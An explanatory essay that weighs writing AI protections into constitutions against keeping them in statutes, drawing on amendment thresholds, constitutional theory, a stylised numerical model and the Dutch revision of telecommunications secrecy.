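# Entrenching AI rules in constitutions or keeping them in ordinary legislation

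## Constitutions, statutes and what it takes to change each

Governments can put protections against harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in ordinary legislation (statutes) or in a constitution. These protections include limits on surveillance and on automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes wholly or mainly on its own. A legislature can pass, amend or repeal a statute by its normal procedure, usually a simple majority. A constitution is the law that sets up a state's institutions and limits what they may do. Nearly all AI rules so far are statutes, or regulations that officials issue under statutes, but legislators in Greece and in some US states have proposed constitutional ones.

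Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change or repeal than an ordinary statute. A constitution's amendment threshold is the set of votes, delays or referendums required to change it. Entrenchment makes a rule harder for a later government to weaken, but also harder to fix if the drafters made a mistake or the technology changes.

### Degrees of entrenchment

Amendment thresholds vary widely, so knowing only that a rule is constitutional gives a reader little idea of how hard it is to change. The table lists texts roughly from easiest to hardest to change.

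| Text | To propose a change | To adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act of the UK Parliament | Simple majority | Nothing further beyond royal assent, a formality |
| California constitution | Two-thirds of each house, or a voters' petition | Simple majority of votes cast |
| New Hampshire constitution | 60% of each chamber | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| US Constitution | Two-thirds of each house of Congress | Three-quarters of the states |
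| EU treaties | Agreement of every member government | Ratification by every member state |

The UK has no entrenched law in the strict sense, as Young explains in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, a paper for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The Westminster Parliament can legislate on any subject, but it cannot bind a later Parliament on the content of legislation or the process for making it. If an AI act declared that only a two-thirds majority could weaken it, the next Parliament could repeal that declaration by a simple majority.

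British courts have developed a weaker kind of protection. Normally, when two acts conflict, the later one wins, even if it doesn't mention the earlier one, but courts exempt certain "constitutional statutes" from this rule. Young imagines an act that guarantees women equal pay and a later act that gives male firefighters more than female ones. If the first is a constitutional statute, it still applies unless the second makes clear that Parliament meant to override it. Judges can also declare an act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the act stays in force and the declaration only puts political pressure on the government to change it.

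In California, a constitutional amendment can be proposed by two-thirds of the members of each house of the legislature or by voters through a petition, according to Ballotpedia's *Article XVIII, California Constitution*. A simple majority of votes cast then adopts it. The petition needs signatures equal to 8% of the votes in the last election for governor, which the California Secretary of State put at 874,641 for the 2026 election cycle. A petition for a statute needs 5%, or 546,651. A group already planning to go to the voters would therefore need about 328,000 more signatures to propose a rule as a constitutional amendment instead of a statute. Even the statute would be somewhat entrenched, because the legislature can amend a statute passed by voters (an initiative statute) only on limited terms.

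New Hampshire requires two-thirds of the popular vote to amend its constitution, the highest threshold among the 11 states that Ballotpedia's *State Ballot Measure Monthly* (2025) counted as requiring a supermajority or setting some other special threshold. Both this requirement and the 60% required in the legislature have stopped proposals that had majority support. In May 2026 the state's House of Representatives voted 193 to 148 for an amendment against income taxes, which left it 43 votes short. Landrigan (2026), in *Anti-Income Tax Constitutional Amendment in New Hampshire Falls Short*, explained that the 60% applies to all 393 members, present or not, so an absence in effect counts as a vote against. In November 2024 just under 66% of voters supported changing the retirement age for judges, which was also too few, and the age stayed at 70, where the constitution has set it since 1792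 (NHPR, 2024).

Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. Thirteen states can therefore block a change that the other 37 want. A convention can also propose amendments if two-thirds of the states ask for one, but this has never happened. The newspaper columnist Falce counts 27 successful amendments out of nearly 12,000 proposals. Members of the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025) introduced 69 proposals, and none advanced.

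The European Union has no single document called a constitution, but its founding treaties serve many of the same functions. Under the ordinary procedure for revising them, all the member governments must agree on a text, and each of the 27 states must then ratify it under its own rules, so a single refusal can stop the process. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, and it came into force only after they approved it in a second referendum the following year.

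Some amendment procedures require delay as well as large majorities. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Nevada voters must approve a citizen-initiated amendment at two consecutive elections. Greece requires two successive parliaments to act. A few provisions cannot be amended at all. Germany's constitution, for instance, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity.

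### Which law prevails

In most countries with a written constitution, courts will not enforce a statute that contradicts it. If they did, a high threshold for amendment would achieve little, because the legislature could get around the constitution with an ordinary statute. If a constitution barred the police from tracking people by facial recognition without a warrant, and the legislature then passed an act permitting it, a person the police had tracked could ask a court to set the act aside. The Netherlands is an exception. Its constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional, so the legislature decides whether its own acts comply.

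In the United States, valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, including a provision of a state constitution. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when nobody could comply with both the state rule and the federal one. To be valid, a federal law must fall within the powers that the US Constitution gives Congress.

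The US Constitution also overrides state constitutions. Dinan (2026), in *State constitutional amendment processes and development of state declarations of rights*, gives the example of a clause in Virginia's constitution that barred recognition of same-sex marriage. The clause became unenforceable in 2015, when the US Supreme Court held in *Obergefell* that same-sex couples have a right to marry. It was still in Virginia's constitution in early 2026, awaiting formal repeal.

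Entrenching AI rules in a state constitution protects them from the state's own legislature but not from Congress. A valid federal statute would override a clause approved by two-thirds of New Hampshire's voters just as it would override a state statute.

EU law has a similar priority over the national law of member states. Young describes how British courts, while the UK was a member, had to set aside national legislation to the extent that it conflicted with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice holds that this priority extends to national constitutions. Several national constitutional courts, including Germany's, accept that only with reservations.

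### What kind of clause it is

Two clauses that are equally hard to amend can differ greatly in how people can use them in court. Courts can apply a self-executing clause without an implementing statute. If such a clause provided that nobody may lose a public benefit through an automated decision alone, a claimant who lost payments that way could sue as soon as it took effect.

An enabling clause requires or allows the legislature to regulate a subject and leaves the content to statute. A clause reading "The legislature shall regulate the use of AI in hiring" would not protect job applicants until the legislature acted. Even then, the protection would be in ordinary legislation, which a later majority could weaken without changing the clause. Enabling clauses are useful where the legislature's power is in doubt or where the constitution would otherwise prevent it from acting. In November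 2025, Texas voters approved one that allows the legislature to exempt certain property from tax (HeinOnline, *State Constitutions Illustrated*, 2025).

Other clauses only state an aim. For example, one might declare that the state promotes AI in the service of human dignity. Lawyers call such language hortatory, and US state constitutions contain a lot of it. Dinan notes that Virginia's 1776 declaration of rights listed frugality among the virtues that free government depends on. A revision in 1870 dropped the word and the 1902 constitution restored it, but neither change gave anyone a claim they could take to court.

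The wording also determines whom a right binds. Constitutional rights have traditionally limited the state, and most of those in the US Constitution still limit only governments. A right of this kind against facial recognition would stop a city's police from scanning a crowd but would not stop a supermarket from scanning its customers. Lawyers say a constitutional right has horizontal effect when it applies against private parties such as companies.

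The Illinois constitution of 1971 contains both types of clause, in adjacent sections. Its guarantee of sex equality, which Dinan quotes, restrains "the State or its units of local government and school districts". The next section protects people with disabilities from discrimination in the hiring and promotion practices of "any employer". An AI clause on the second model, such as a right to human review of an automated job rejection, would bind private companies that screen applicants with software. Courts in some countries reach a similar result indirectly, by interpreting contract or employment law in light of constitutional rights. Private companies build most AI systems and run many of them, so if a clause bound only the state, much of AI would still have to be regulated by statute.

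### How rigid constitutions are in practice

Scholars measure a constitution's rigidity in two main ways. They score the formal amendment procedure, with more points for each extra vote or larger majority it requires, or they count how often a country amends its text. A related measure is how long a constitution lasts before the country replaces it.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, is the standard work on how long constitutions last. They studied national constitutions since 1789 and put their life expectancy at about 19 years. The US Constitution, in force since 1789, is a rare exception. They also found that, within limits, constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, plausibly because a country that cannot adapt its constitution has more reason to discard it. An entrenched clause can thus disappear with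 the rest of the document, even if the threshold for amending it is never met.

US states amend their constitutions far more often than the country amends the federal one. By the count in Wake Forest University's *Number and length of state constitutions and proposed and adopted amendments* (2024), the 50 current state constitutions had taken on 6,978 amendments after the 2024 election, an average of about 140 each. Another 22 passed in 2025, according to Wake Forest University's *State Constitutional Amendments Proposed and Approved in 2025* (2026), and 17 of those were in Texas. (Counts differ somewhat: Ryan (2026), in *The average state constitution has been amended 130 times*, gives the lower average of the title.) Dividing by the age of each document gives a better comparison:

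| Constitution | In force since | Amendments | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 1879 | 542 | About 3 months |
| Texas | 1876 | 530 | About 3 months |
| New Hampshire | 1784 | 147 | About 20 months |
| Illinois | 1971 | 16 | About 3 years |
| United States | 1789 | 27 | About 9 years |

State amendments can also come quickly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Kelo* that governments may take private land for economic development. Dinan reports that several states amended their constitutions to forbid this the next year, and that about a dozen did so in all. In June 2022 the Court held in *Dobbs* that the federal constitution does not protect abortion, and by November voters in three states had added protections to their state constitutions. Dinan calls the federal amendment process "relatively inaccessible", and rights at that level develop mainly through court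 rulings.

The thresholds must partly explain these differences at the extremes. But Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), found that the formal procedure is a poor predictor of how often countries amend their constitutions. The rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor. They interpret this as a sign of "amendment culture", a shared attitude to whether constitutional change is normal or exceptional. But a past rate also reflects anything else that stays the same from one constitution to the next, such as a country's party system. The finding about the formal rules does not depend on which explanation is right.

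The American states fit the same pattern. Florida has required 60% of the vote for amendments since 2006, while California requires a simple majority. Yet from 2003 through 2025, Florida's voters approved 47 of 73 proposals (64%) and California's approved 36 of 75 (48%), according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional amendments since 2003*. Sponsors in Florida may hold back proposals that they expect to lose, so the threshold may block some amendments before they reach the ballot. Illinois requires a three-fifths vote in each house of the legislature to propose an amendment, compared with two-thirds in Louisiana, but Illinois has adopted only 16 amendments since 1971, while Louisiana has adopted 222 since 1975.

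Differences in length probably explain part of that gap. Wake Forest University puts the Louisiana constitution at 76,730 words and the Illinois one at 16,401, while the US Constitution, with all its amendments, has fewer than 8,000. Long constitutions contain tax rates, budget formulas and other details that most places leave to statute, and such details go out of date. Frequent amendment may also make a constitution longer, since most amendments add words.

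## The arguments for entrenching AI rules and for keeping them changeable

The arguments for and against entrenching AI rules each depend on several claims about legislatures, courts and technology.

The argument for entrenchment has four premises:

- Statutes erode under lobbying or in emergencies.
- Today's lawmakers can identify interests that will still deserve protection decades from now.
- A hard amendment rule holds governments to the text in practice.
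- Courts will apply the text sensibly to technology its drafters never saw.

The argument for ordinary legislation also has four:

- Knowledge about AI is still arriving.
- An error costs more in a constitution, because it is harder to remove.
- Legislatures do revise statutes in time.
- A text general enough to last may be too vague to decide cases.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also objects to entrenchment because, in his view, later majorities are entitled to make their own law, even if an earlier majority would have chosen better. This objection doesn't depend on any forecast.

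### Precommitment

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Many writers have defended constitutions on the same grounds, arguing that a community that expects to decide badly under pressure can rule out some decisions in advance. Philosophers call this precommitment. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, did much to popularise the comparison. His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early version from Spinoza, who thought that a king's ministers obey him fully when they refuse an order that breaks the fundamental laws.

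Emergencies provide the clearest argument for entrenching AI rules. A legislature that had barred the police from tracking people by facial recognition without a warrant might repeal the rule within weeks of a terrorist attack and regret it later. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, widening surveillance powers in several existing statutes. Only one senator voted against it.

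Waldron thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails. The Hungarian philosopher Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Waldron's objections and tries to answer them. Panics pass quickly, so a compulsory delay would deal with them and leave the majority in charge. A legislature could, for example, require two votes six months apart before the police gained any new power to use AI. (A delay helps less against lobbying, which is constant.)

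Ulysses also knows to trust the decision he makes before he hears the Sirens, because their song will impair his judgment. Two legislatures twenty years apart usually just disagree, so if the legislature of 2046 wants software to decide asylum claims, the legislature of 2026 has no special standing to call that a temptation. And Ulysses's crew follow an exact instruction, whereas judges who apply a phrase like "human dignity" have to work out for themselves what it requires.

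Kis accepts both differences but argues that they count equally against elected legislatures, which Waldron supports. Representatives can also disagree with most citizens, and they too use their own judgment instead of taking instructions. Kis would ask which procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions. People could then bind themselves to the better one without assuming that anyone will later become irrational. For AI, the question is whether courts working from a fixed text make fewer mistakes than legislatures do.

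Elster came to doubt the comparison between constitutions and self-binding. *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2006) observes that constitutions bind much less tightly than a savings scheme that locks up your money until Christmas. A special convention also disbands after writing a constitution, so it has no lasting self to bind. A legislature that writes rules for later legislatures comes a little closer to binding itself.

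The political theorist Stephen Holmes has offered a different defence. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asked how a framework ratified two centuries ago can have such power over people now. His answer, as Kis reports it, is that a group can't decide anything while its decision procedure is open to challenge, so fixing the procedure enables later generations to govern themselves. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), he uses a similar point against the Ulysses story. Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew, whereas a population without decision rules cannot give itself orders.

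This defence covers few AI rules. It would support a clause against using AI to falsify a vote count or secretly remove eligible voters from the rolls. A limit on facial recognition in supermarkets has nothing to do with how a community makes its decisions, so it would need another justification.

### Lobbying and broken promises

Companies that sell AI have a lot at stake in each rule and can afford to lobby every year, while the many people a rule protects each have little to gain from fighting over it. Ahmad and Islam, in *Embedding AI in the Constitution of Bangladesh*, make this a main reason for constitutional AI rules. They describe legislation as reactive and prone to shift with political cycles, lobbying and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to regulate it.

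But companies can lobby constitutional drafters and voters too, and anything they win there lasts longer. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a California initiative statute that let them keep treating app-based drivers as independent contractors. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house. Supporters of entrenchment can reply that a campaign for a constitutional amendment at least happens in public, whereas a legislature can weaken a statute with one line in a budget bill. How much protection entrenchment gives depends on the amendment threshold. In California, where a simple majority of voters can amend the constitution, an industry with enough money can try again at the next election.

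Even a government with no lobbyists to please may have a reason to go back on a good rule. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government promises patents to encourage research. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Inventors who foresee this do less research. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best later, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their goals.

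The same problem could arise with AI and medical records. Suppose a government promises that nobody will use hospital records to train software that detects benefit fraud. Patients who trust the promise will speak frankly to their doctors, but once the records exist, the government could use them to catch some fraud at little cost. Patients who expect it to break the promise may hold things back from the start. They have more reason to trust the promise if a later majority cannot easily break it. Holmes gives the financial example of a government that can borrow at lower interest because it has credibly committed itself to repaying its loans.

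This argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational, so it avoids Waldron's objection to the Ulysses analogy. But it applies only where people change their behaviour because they trust the rule. Someone refused a loan by a biased model would probably have applied whether or not they trusted the rule. A promise can also be credible without being in a constitution. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England owe their independence to ordinary statutes, and legislatures have mostly left it alone.

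### What drafters can know about AI

People have valued privacy, equal treatment and a chance to contest official decisions under very different technologies, and they will probably value them under later forms of AI as well. However, the best way to protect these interests can change.

A constitutional clause guaranteeing that a human doctor makes every diagnosis would harm the patients it was meant to protect if software came to make fewer errors than doctors. A legislature could repeal a statute with the same guarantee within months. In a state like New Hampshire, repealing the clause would take supermajorities of both legislators and voters, and doctors worried about their jobs would have a strong reason to campaign against repeal.

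Drafters can reduce this risk with a technology-neutral clause, which states the interest it protects without naming a device or technique. A right to competent diagnosis, for example, would still apply after a change in who or what diagnoses best, though judges would have to decide what counts as competent.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A constitutional clause based on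 that advice would have covered dust but not lead in petrol.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. This favours statutes, especially ones with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. But waiting can also make a choice hard to reverse. If a city waits ten years to see what facial recognition does, its police will have built their procedures around it, suppliers will have contracts to defend, and a ban will be much harder to pass. An early restriction keeps the choice open, provided that someone can lift it later. This is a good argument for acting early, but an ordinary statute is enough to do that.

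Legislatures do not always use their freedom to revise statutes. The EU and Colorado both revised their AI statutes soon after passing them, but other statutes become outdated. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let the government obtain emails without a warrant once they had been in storage for more than 180 days, a rule written when few people kept old emails on a server. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill.

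A constitutional clause with the same flaw would probably have been even harder to fix. A legislature needs at least as many votes to propose a constitutional amendment as to amend a statute, so whatever stops it from doing the latter will usually stop it from doing the former. The main exceptions are places where voters can propose amendments themselves, and clauses worded loosely enough for a court to update.

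### Whether an entrenched text binds governments

A constitution that is hard to amend can still be easy to ignore. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks what holds a government to its constitution. Courts and the separation of powers may do so, but then something has to hold the government to those institutions, and Levinson asks why anyone should expect them to be more stable than the commitments they protect. A government that no longer wanted to limit AI surveillance could leave a constitutional limit in place but appoint judges who read it narrowly, or cut the regulator's budget.

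In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested whether constitutional rights change what governments do. They compared what constitutions promise on six political rights with how well governments protect those rights in practice. They expected constitutional protection to make more difference for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, than for rights that people exercise alone.

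Chilton and Versteeg's later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, covered more rights. Their summary, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, reports that the rights to unionise, form political parties and practise a religion are associated with better outcomes, while free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture and the rights to education and healthcare are not.

Chilton and Versteeg explain the difference by what it takes to punish a government that breaks the rules. Citizens first have to agree that the government has crossed a line, and then enough of them have to act, though protesting may be risky and people prefer not to do it alone. A union or a church can persuade its members that the government has broken the rules and assure them that others will turn out. It also has its own reasons to resist, because the government is attacking its core activity. Chilton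 and Versteeg found that this can work even under autocrats who want to look law-abiding, but a sufficiently determined government gets its way in the end. They prefer to think of rights as speed bumps that slow a government down rather than ropes that bind it.

These findings are correlations. A country with strong unions may be more likely both to write a right to unionise into its constitution and to respect that right. The findings also come from comparing having a constitutional right with not having one, so they don't show how well a statute would have protected the same right.

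Still, the theory is discouraging for most proposed AI rights, such as the rights to an explanation, to human review and to freedom from biometric tracking, because individuals exercise them alone. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and rejected applicants have no union to act for them. If Chilton and Versteeg are right, giving trade unions a constitutional right to bargain over AI at work would probably achieve more than giving everyone a right to fair algorithms.

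An official body might partly fill the gap. Ahmad and Islam propose that Bangladesh's constitution establish a Digital Rights Commission to investigate complaints and assess whether AI systems are fair and transparent. A commission could act for people who don't know that software has harmed them. But unlike a union or a church, it would normally depend on the state for its budget and appointments.

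### Vague text and the judges who apply it

Ahmad and Islam's draft clause shows how much an AI right can leave to judges. It would entitle every person to "meaningful explanations of decisions made by automated systems affecting their rights or interests". Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and the bank names the three factors that counted most. The applicant could argue that this explanation is not meaningful without the weight of each factor, and the bank could reply that a layperson would not understand the weights. The text allows both readings, so the judge would in effect be making the rule.

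A more exact clause requiring the bank to list the five most influential inputs and their weights would decide the case, but it might be useless for a system that reads an applicant's whole correspondence and has no short list of inputs.

Supporters of entrenchment can point out that general clauses have lasted because judges adapt them. Courts now apply free speech guarantees written in the age of the printing press to the internet, without any amendment. Each precedent also makes a vague phrase more definite. But the law stays uncertain in the meantime, and judges see only the disputes that someone brings, often years after a system came into use. Later judges can also use their freedom to adapt clauses to narrow a right that an earlier court read broadly. The American scholars Orin Kerr and Daniel Solove have debated whether courts or legislatures handle new surveillance technology better.

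### The democratic objection

Even if courts applied an entrenched clause well, Waldron would object to it. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that citizens disagree in good faith about which rights people have, and that each should have an equal say in deciding. A supermajority rule gives more weight to those who prefer the existing text. If 65% of New Hampshire's voters wanted to relax a constitutional clause on AI in policing, the other 35% could block the change.

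The philosopher David Estlund notes that Waldron needs the strong claim that someone could reasonably reject any position on rights, justice or fairness. Disagreement about rights isn't enough, since some people disagree for crazy or vicious reasons. But the stronger claim is open to the objection that reasonable people also disagree about majority rule.

Waldron also thinks it presumptuous for drafters to assume that majorities will use their power to crush minorities. With automated decisions, neglect by the majority may be the bigger danger. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Most voters had no contact with the system and little reason to ask about it. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, but this democratic response came too late for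 many of the families.

Supporters may say that the people themselves adopted the clause, but Waldron answers that an undemocratic policy remains undemocratic even if a people adopts it by democratic vote. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defends precommitment against this criticism and looks for the conditions under which constitutional rights are democratic.

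The subject of a clause seems to matter at least as much as how it was adopted. A ban on governments secretly using AI to manipulate voters would help later majorities make up their own minds. A clause on how hospitals may use diagnostic software would take an ordinary policy choice away from those majorities, and it is much harder to justify to someone who shares Waldron's view.

### Detailed constitutions that change often

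Most of these arguments assume that constitutions are short, general and hard to change. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, used data on national and US state constitutions to show that most democratic constitutions are not like this. They are revised often, which makes them poorly suited to entrenching anything. Versteeg and Zackin conclude that the drafters instead controlled officials and judges by writing very specific text and updating it as circumstances changed.

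Voters could treat AI the same way. They might adopt a clause that lists the permitted police uses of facial recognition and replace the list every few years. Judges would have little room to interpret the clause, and the legislature could not repeal it alone. California's amendment procedure would allow this, but the federal one is far too slow.

Such a clause protects voters from their officials but does little for a minority that most voters dislike or overlook. It also depends on someone updating it, and even in California each update would need a new amendment, so an outdated list could easily stay in force for years.

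Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, favour making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and giving a few articles or principles stronger protection. A drafter could put the right to contest an automated decision in the protected part and the rules on notices and audits in the rest. The more changeable rules can also go in ordinary legislation, in which case the constitutional clause sets a minimum level of protection that statutes may raise but not lower.

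### Scholars who would constitutionalise AI

Ahmad and Islam wrote while Bangladesh was reconsidering its whole constitution. After the uprising of August 2024, the interim government set up a Constitution Reform Commission, which Ahmad and Islam saw as a rare chance to include AI. Besides warning about lobbying, they argue that AI statutes tend to cover one sector at a time, so a patient might have protections that a criminal defendant lacks. They also think constitution-making involves the public more directly than legislation does, and they want fundamental rights to bind powerful technology companies as well as the state.

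Some of these arguments support better statutes. The EU's AI Act is an ordinary law and covers many sectors at once. Ahmad and Islam also fault legislation for changing too often, yet they worry that it won't keep up with AI. They say that a future-ready constitution "does not require rigidity". Their stronger points, about horizontal effect and a constitution's priority over other laws, don't depend on a high amendment threshold.

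Simoncini (2026), a law professor in Florence, writes in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI* that constitutions in continental Europe first limited kings, largely by moving their power to parliaments. After the totalitarian regimes of the early twentieth century, Europeans adopted rigid constitutions to limit parliaments too. Simoncini argues that a third kind of power has now appeared, which either a company or a state can hold. He calls it cybernetic power, the ability to govern people's behaviour by controlling the information they receive.

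The postwar constitutions are probably the best historical support for entrenchment, since their drafters had seen ordinary law fail as the only safeguard. But Simoncini doesn't think older legal tools will be enough for AI. He wants protection to begin when engineers design a system, under a "hybrid constitutionalism" that works through both law and technology. He also wants lawyers and engineers to train in shared principles. Design rules need technical detail and regular updates, so much of this programme would presumably end up in statutes and technical standards.

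### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how some of these arguments trade off against one another. The numbers are made up. Let:

- p be the chance that a rule still fits the technology at some later date;
- B be the gain from keeping a rule that still fits;
- L be the loss from keeping one that no longer does;
- r be the chance that a legislature wrongly repeals a good statute, and r′ the chance that a good constitutional clause is lost;
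- s be the chance that a legislature corrects a bad statute, and s′ the chance that someone corrects a bad clause.

If the rule still fits, entrenchment lowers the chance of losing it from r to r′, which is worth (r − r′)B. If the rule no longer fits, entrenchment lowers the chance of correcting it from s to s′, which costs (s − s′)L. Entrenchment is therefore better when

p(r − r′)B > (1 − p)(s − s′)L.

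Suppose B and L are both 10, r is 0.4, r′ is 0.05, s is 0.7 and s′ is 0.1. The left side is then 3.5p and the right side is 6(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 0.63. At p = 0.8, entrenchment produces a gain of 2.8 and a loss of 1.2, for a net gain of 1.6. At p = 0.5, the gain is 1.75 and the loss is 3, for a net loss of 1.25.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where an easier amendment procedure changes both r′ and s′.

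| Assumption | Break-even p | Net gain at p = 0.8 | Net gain at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 0.63 | 1.6 | −1.25 |
| Bad rules do twice the harm (L = 20) | 0.77 | 0.4 | −4.25 |
| Lobbyists are stronger (r = 0.7) | 0.48 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Legislatures rarely fix bad statutes (s = 0.3) | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Amendment is easier (r′ = 0.2, s′ = 0.4) | 0.60 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

With these numbers, the choice depends heavily on how often legislatures fix their mistakes. If they rarely do, a statute's flexibility is worth little, and it can make sense to entrench a rule that has less than an even chance of lasting. Making amendment easier barely changes the break-even point but shrinks both the possible gain and the possible loss.

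The value of p also differs from clause to clause. It is probably high for a right to confidential communications and low for a required accuracy rate for facial recognition.

In the model, a rule has one clear meaning. But if the text is vague, whether the rule "fits" depends on how judges interpret it. Judges can also reinterpret a clause without an amendment, which might fix a bad one (raising s′) or weaken a good one (raising r′).

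The model also leaves out time. It gives the same weight to a bad rule that lasts two years as to one that lasts thirty, although the shorter one does less harm. It leaves out the effort of getting a clause adopted too, and people may have no protection at all until it is adopted. Nor does it include Waldron's objection, because someone who thinks that later majorities have a right to decide would not give up that right for a net gain of 1.6.

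## Telegraph and telephone secrecy in the Netherlands and the United States

In 1983 the Netherlands added the telephone and the telegraph to its constitution by name. The US Constitution mentions neither. Its Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, and judges have had to decide whether this protection covers a phone call, an email or a record of where someone's phone has been.

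### The Dutch list

The Dutch constitution first protected the secrecy of letters in 1848. The legal scholar Nieuwenhuis, in *Vertrouwde en virtuele bescherming*, credits the statesman Thorbecke with this protection. Thorbecke thought a letter should be as inviolable as a home. Officials needed a court order to open a letter. The clause restrained only the state, which then ran the postal service.

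When the Dutch government proposed extending the constitutional protection of letters to the telephone and telegraph, it wanted one rule for all three, under which any authority designated by statute could permit interception. The lower house objected that this would weaken the protection of letters. Article 13 was therefore split into two paragraphs. The first still required a court order to open a letter, while the second required only permission from a designated authority, such as a minister, to intercept a phone call or telegram.

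By 1997 the government thought the list was out of date. In its memorandum, which EU Monitor reproduces, the government conceded that lawyers already read "telegraph" broadly, but said the text no longer matched the ways people communicated. It proposed to protect "confidential communication" in any medium.

This neutral wording immediately caused a problem because the government judged confidentiality by how closed a form of communication was. A sealed letter qualified, but a postcard did not. An encrypted file also qualified, but an ordinary email did not, because other people could easily read it. The clause was meant to cover email but seemed to exclude most of it. Nieuwenhuis objected that people who send an email expect only the addressee to read it, just as letter writers do.

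The government then changed its interpretation to cover nearly all email, but the lower house had lost confidence in the term. The house went back to naming letters, telephone and telegraph, and added "comparable" techniques. Nieuwenhuis doubted that this was any clearer, and asked whether a telephone would have counted as comparable if the text had named only letters.

A Senate committee unanimously asked the government to drop the bill, and the interior minister, Peper, withdrew it in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (1999). A commission on fundamental rights in the digital age proposed another text in 2000. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, criticised the drafts that followed in 2001, and the Netherlands then sought guidance from the Council of Europe. A second commission recommended an update in 2010, and the government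 introduced a new bill in 2014.

### Two readings and an election

The Dutch amendment procedure has two readings. In the first, both houses pass an act, by simple majority, declaring that there is reason to consider the change. In the second, held after the lower house is dissolved for an election, both houses vote again and the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

The lower house passed the first reading on 18 April 2017, a month after a general election, and the Senate followed in July. The second reading had to wait for the next election, in March 2021. *Wijziging van de grondwetsherzieningsprocedure* (Breunese, 2021) counts eight constitutional proposals that were waiting for the new lower house. The lower house approved the text in April 2022 and the Senate in July, 25 years after the first bill.

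No party voted against the 2014 bill in either house at either reading, so the two-thirds threshold did not block it. Disputes over wording and the election calendar caused the delay. The change was probably also less urgent because other laws already protected email.

The most important other protection for email was the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 of the Convention, on private life and correspondence, covers email. This was especially useful in the Netherlands, where courts cannot enforce the constitution against an act of parliament but must refuse to apply an act that conflicts with a directly binding treaty provision. Someone challenging a statute on email surveillance would therefore have relied on the Convention even if Article 13 of the constitution had mentioned email.

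The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2014) explained that the legislature used postal, telecommunications and criminal law to impose secrecy on the private companies that took over from the state post and telephone company.

### The technology-neutral text of 2022

Article 13 now protects "the privacy of his correspondence and telecommunications", as translated in FRA's *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*. In Dutch statutes, "telecommunications" covers only electronic communication, but the government gave it a wider meaning in Article 13. Its explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2014), said that non-electronic means of telecommunication might still emerge, though this seemed unlikely.

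Amending a constitutional clause to cover new technology also gives a government the chance to weaken existing protections, as the Dutch update did for letters. Since 1848 even the security services had needed a court order to open a letter. The new text lets the legislature give that decision to someone other than a judge in national security cases. The Raad van State objected that nobody had shown any practical problem with the old rule, but the government wanted the same level of protection for every medium. Two opposition parties regretted the change but supported the bill when the Senate voted in 2017, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Onschendbaarheid brief-, telefoon- en telegraafgeheim* (2017). One of them noted the minister's assurance that the government had no plans to weaken the statutes on letters. Those statutes still require a court order, but a later majority could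 now change them.

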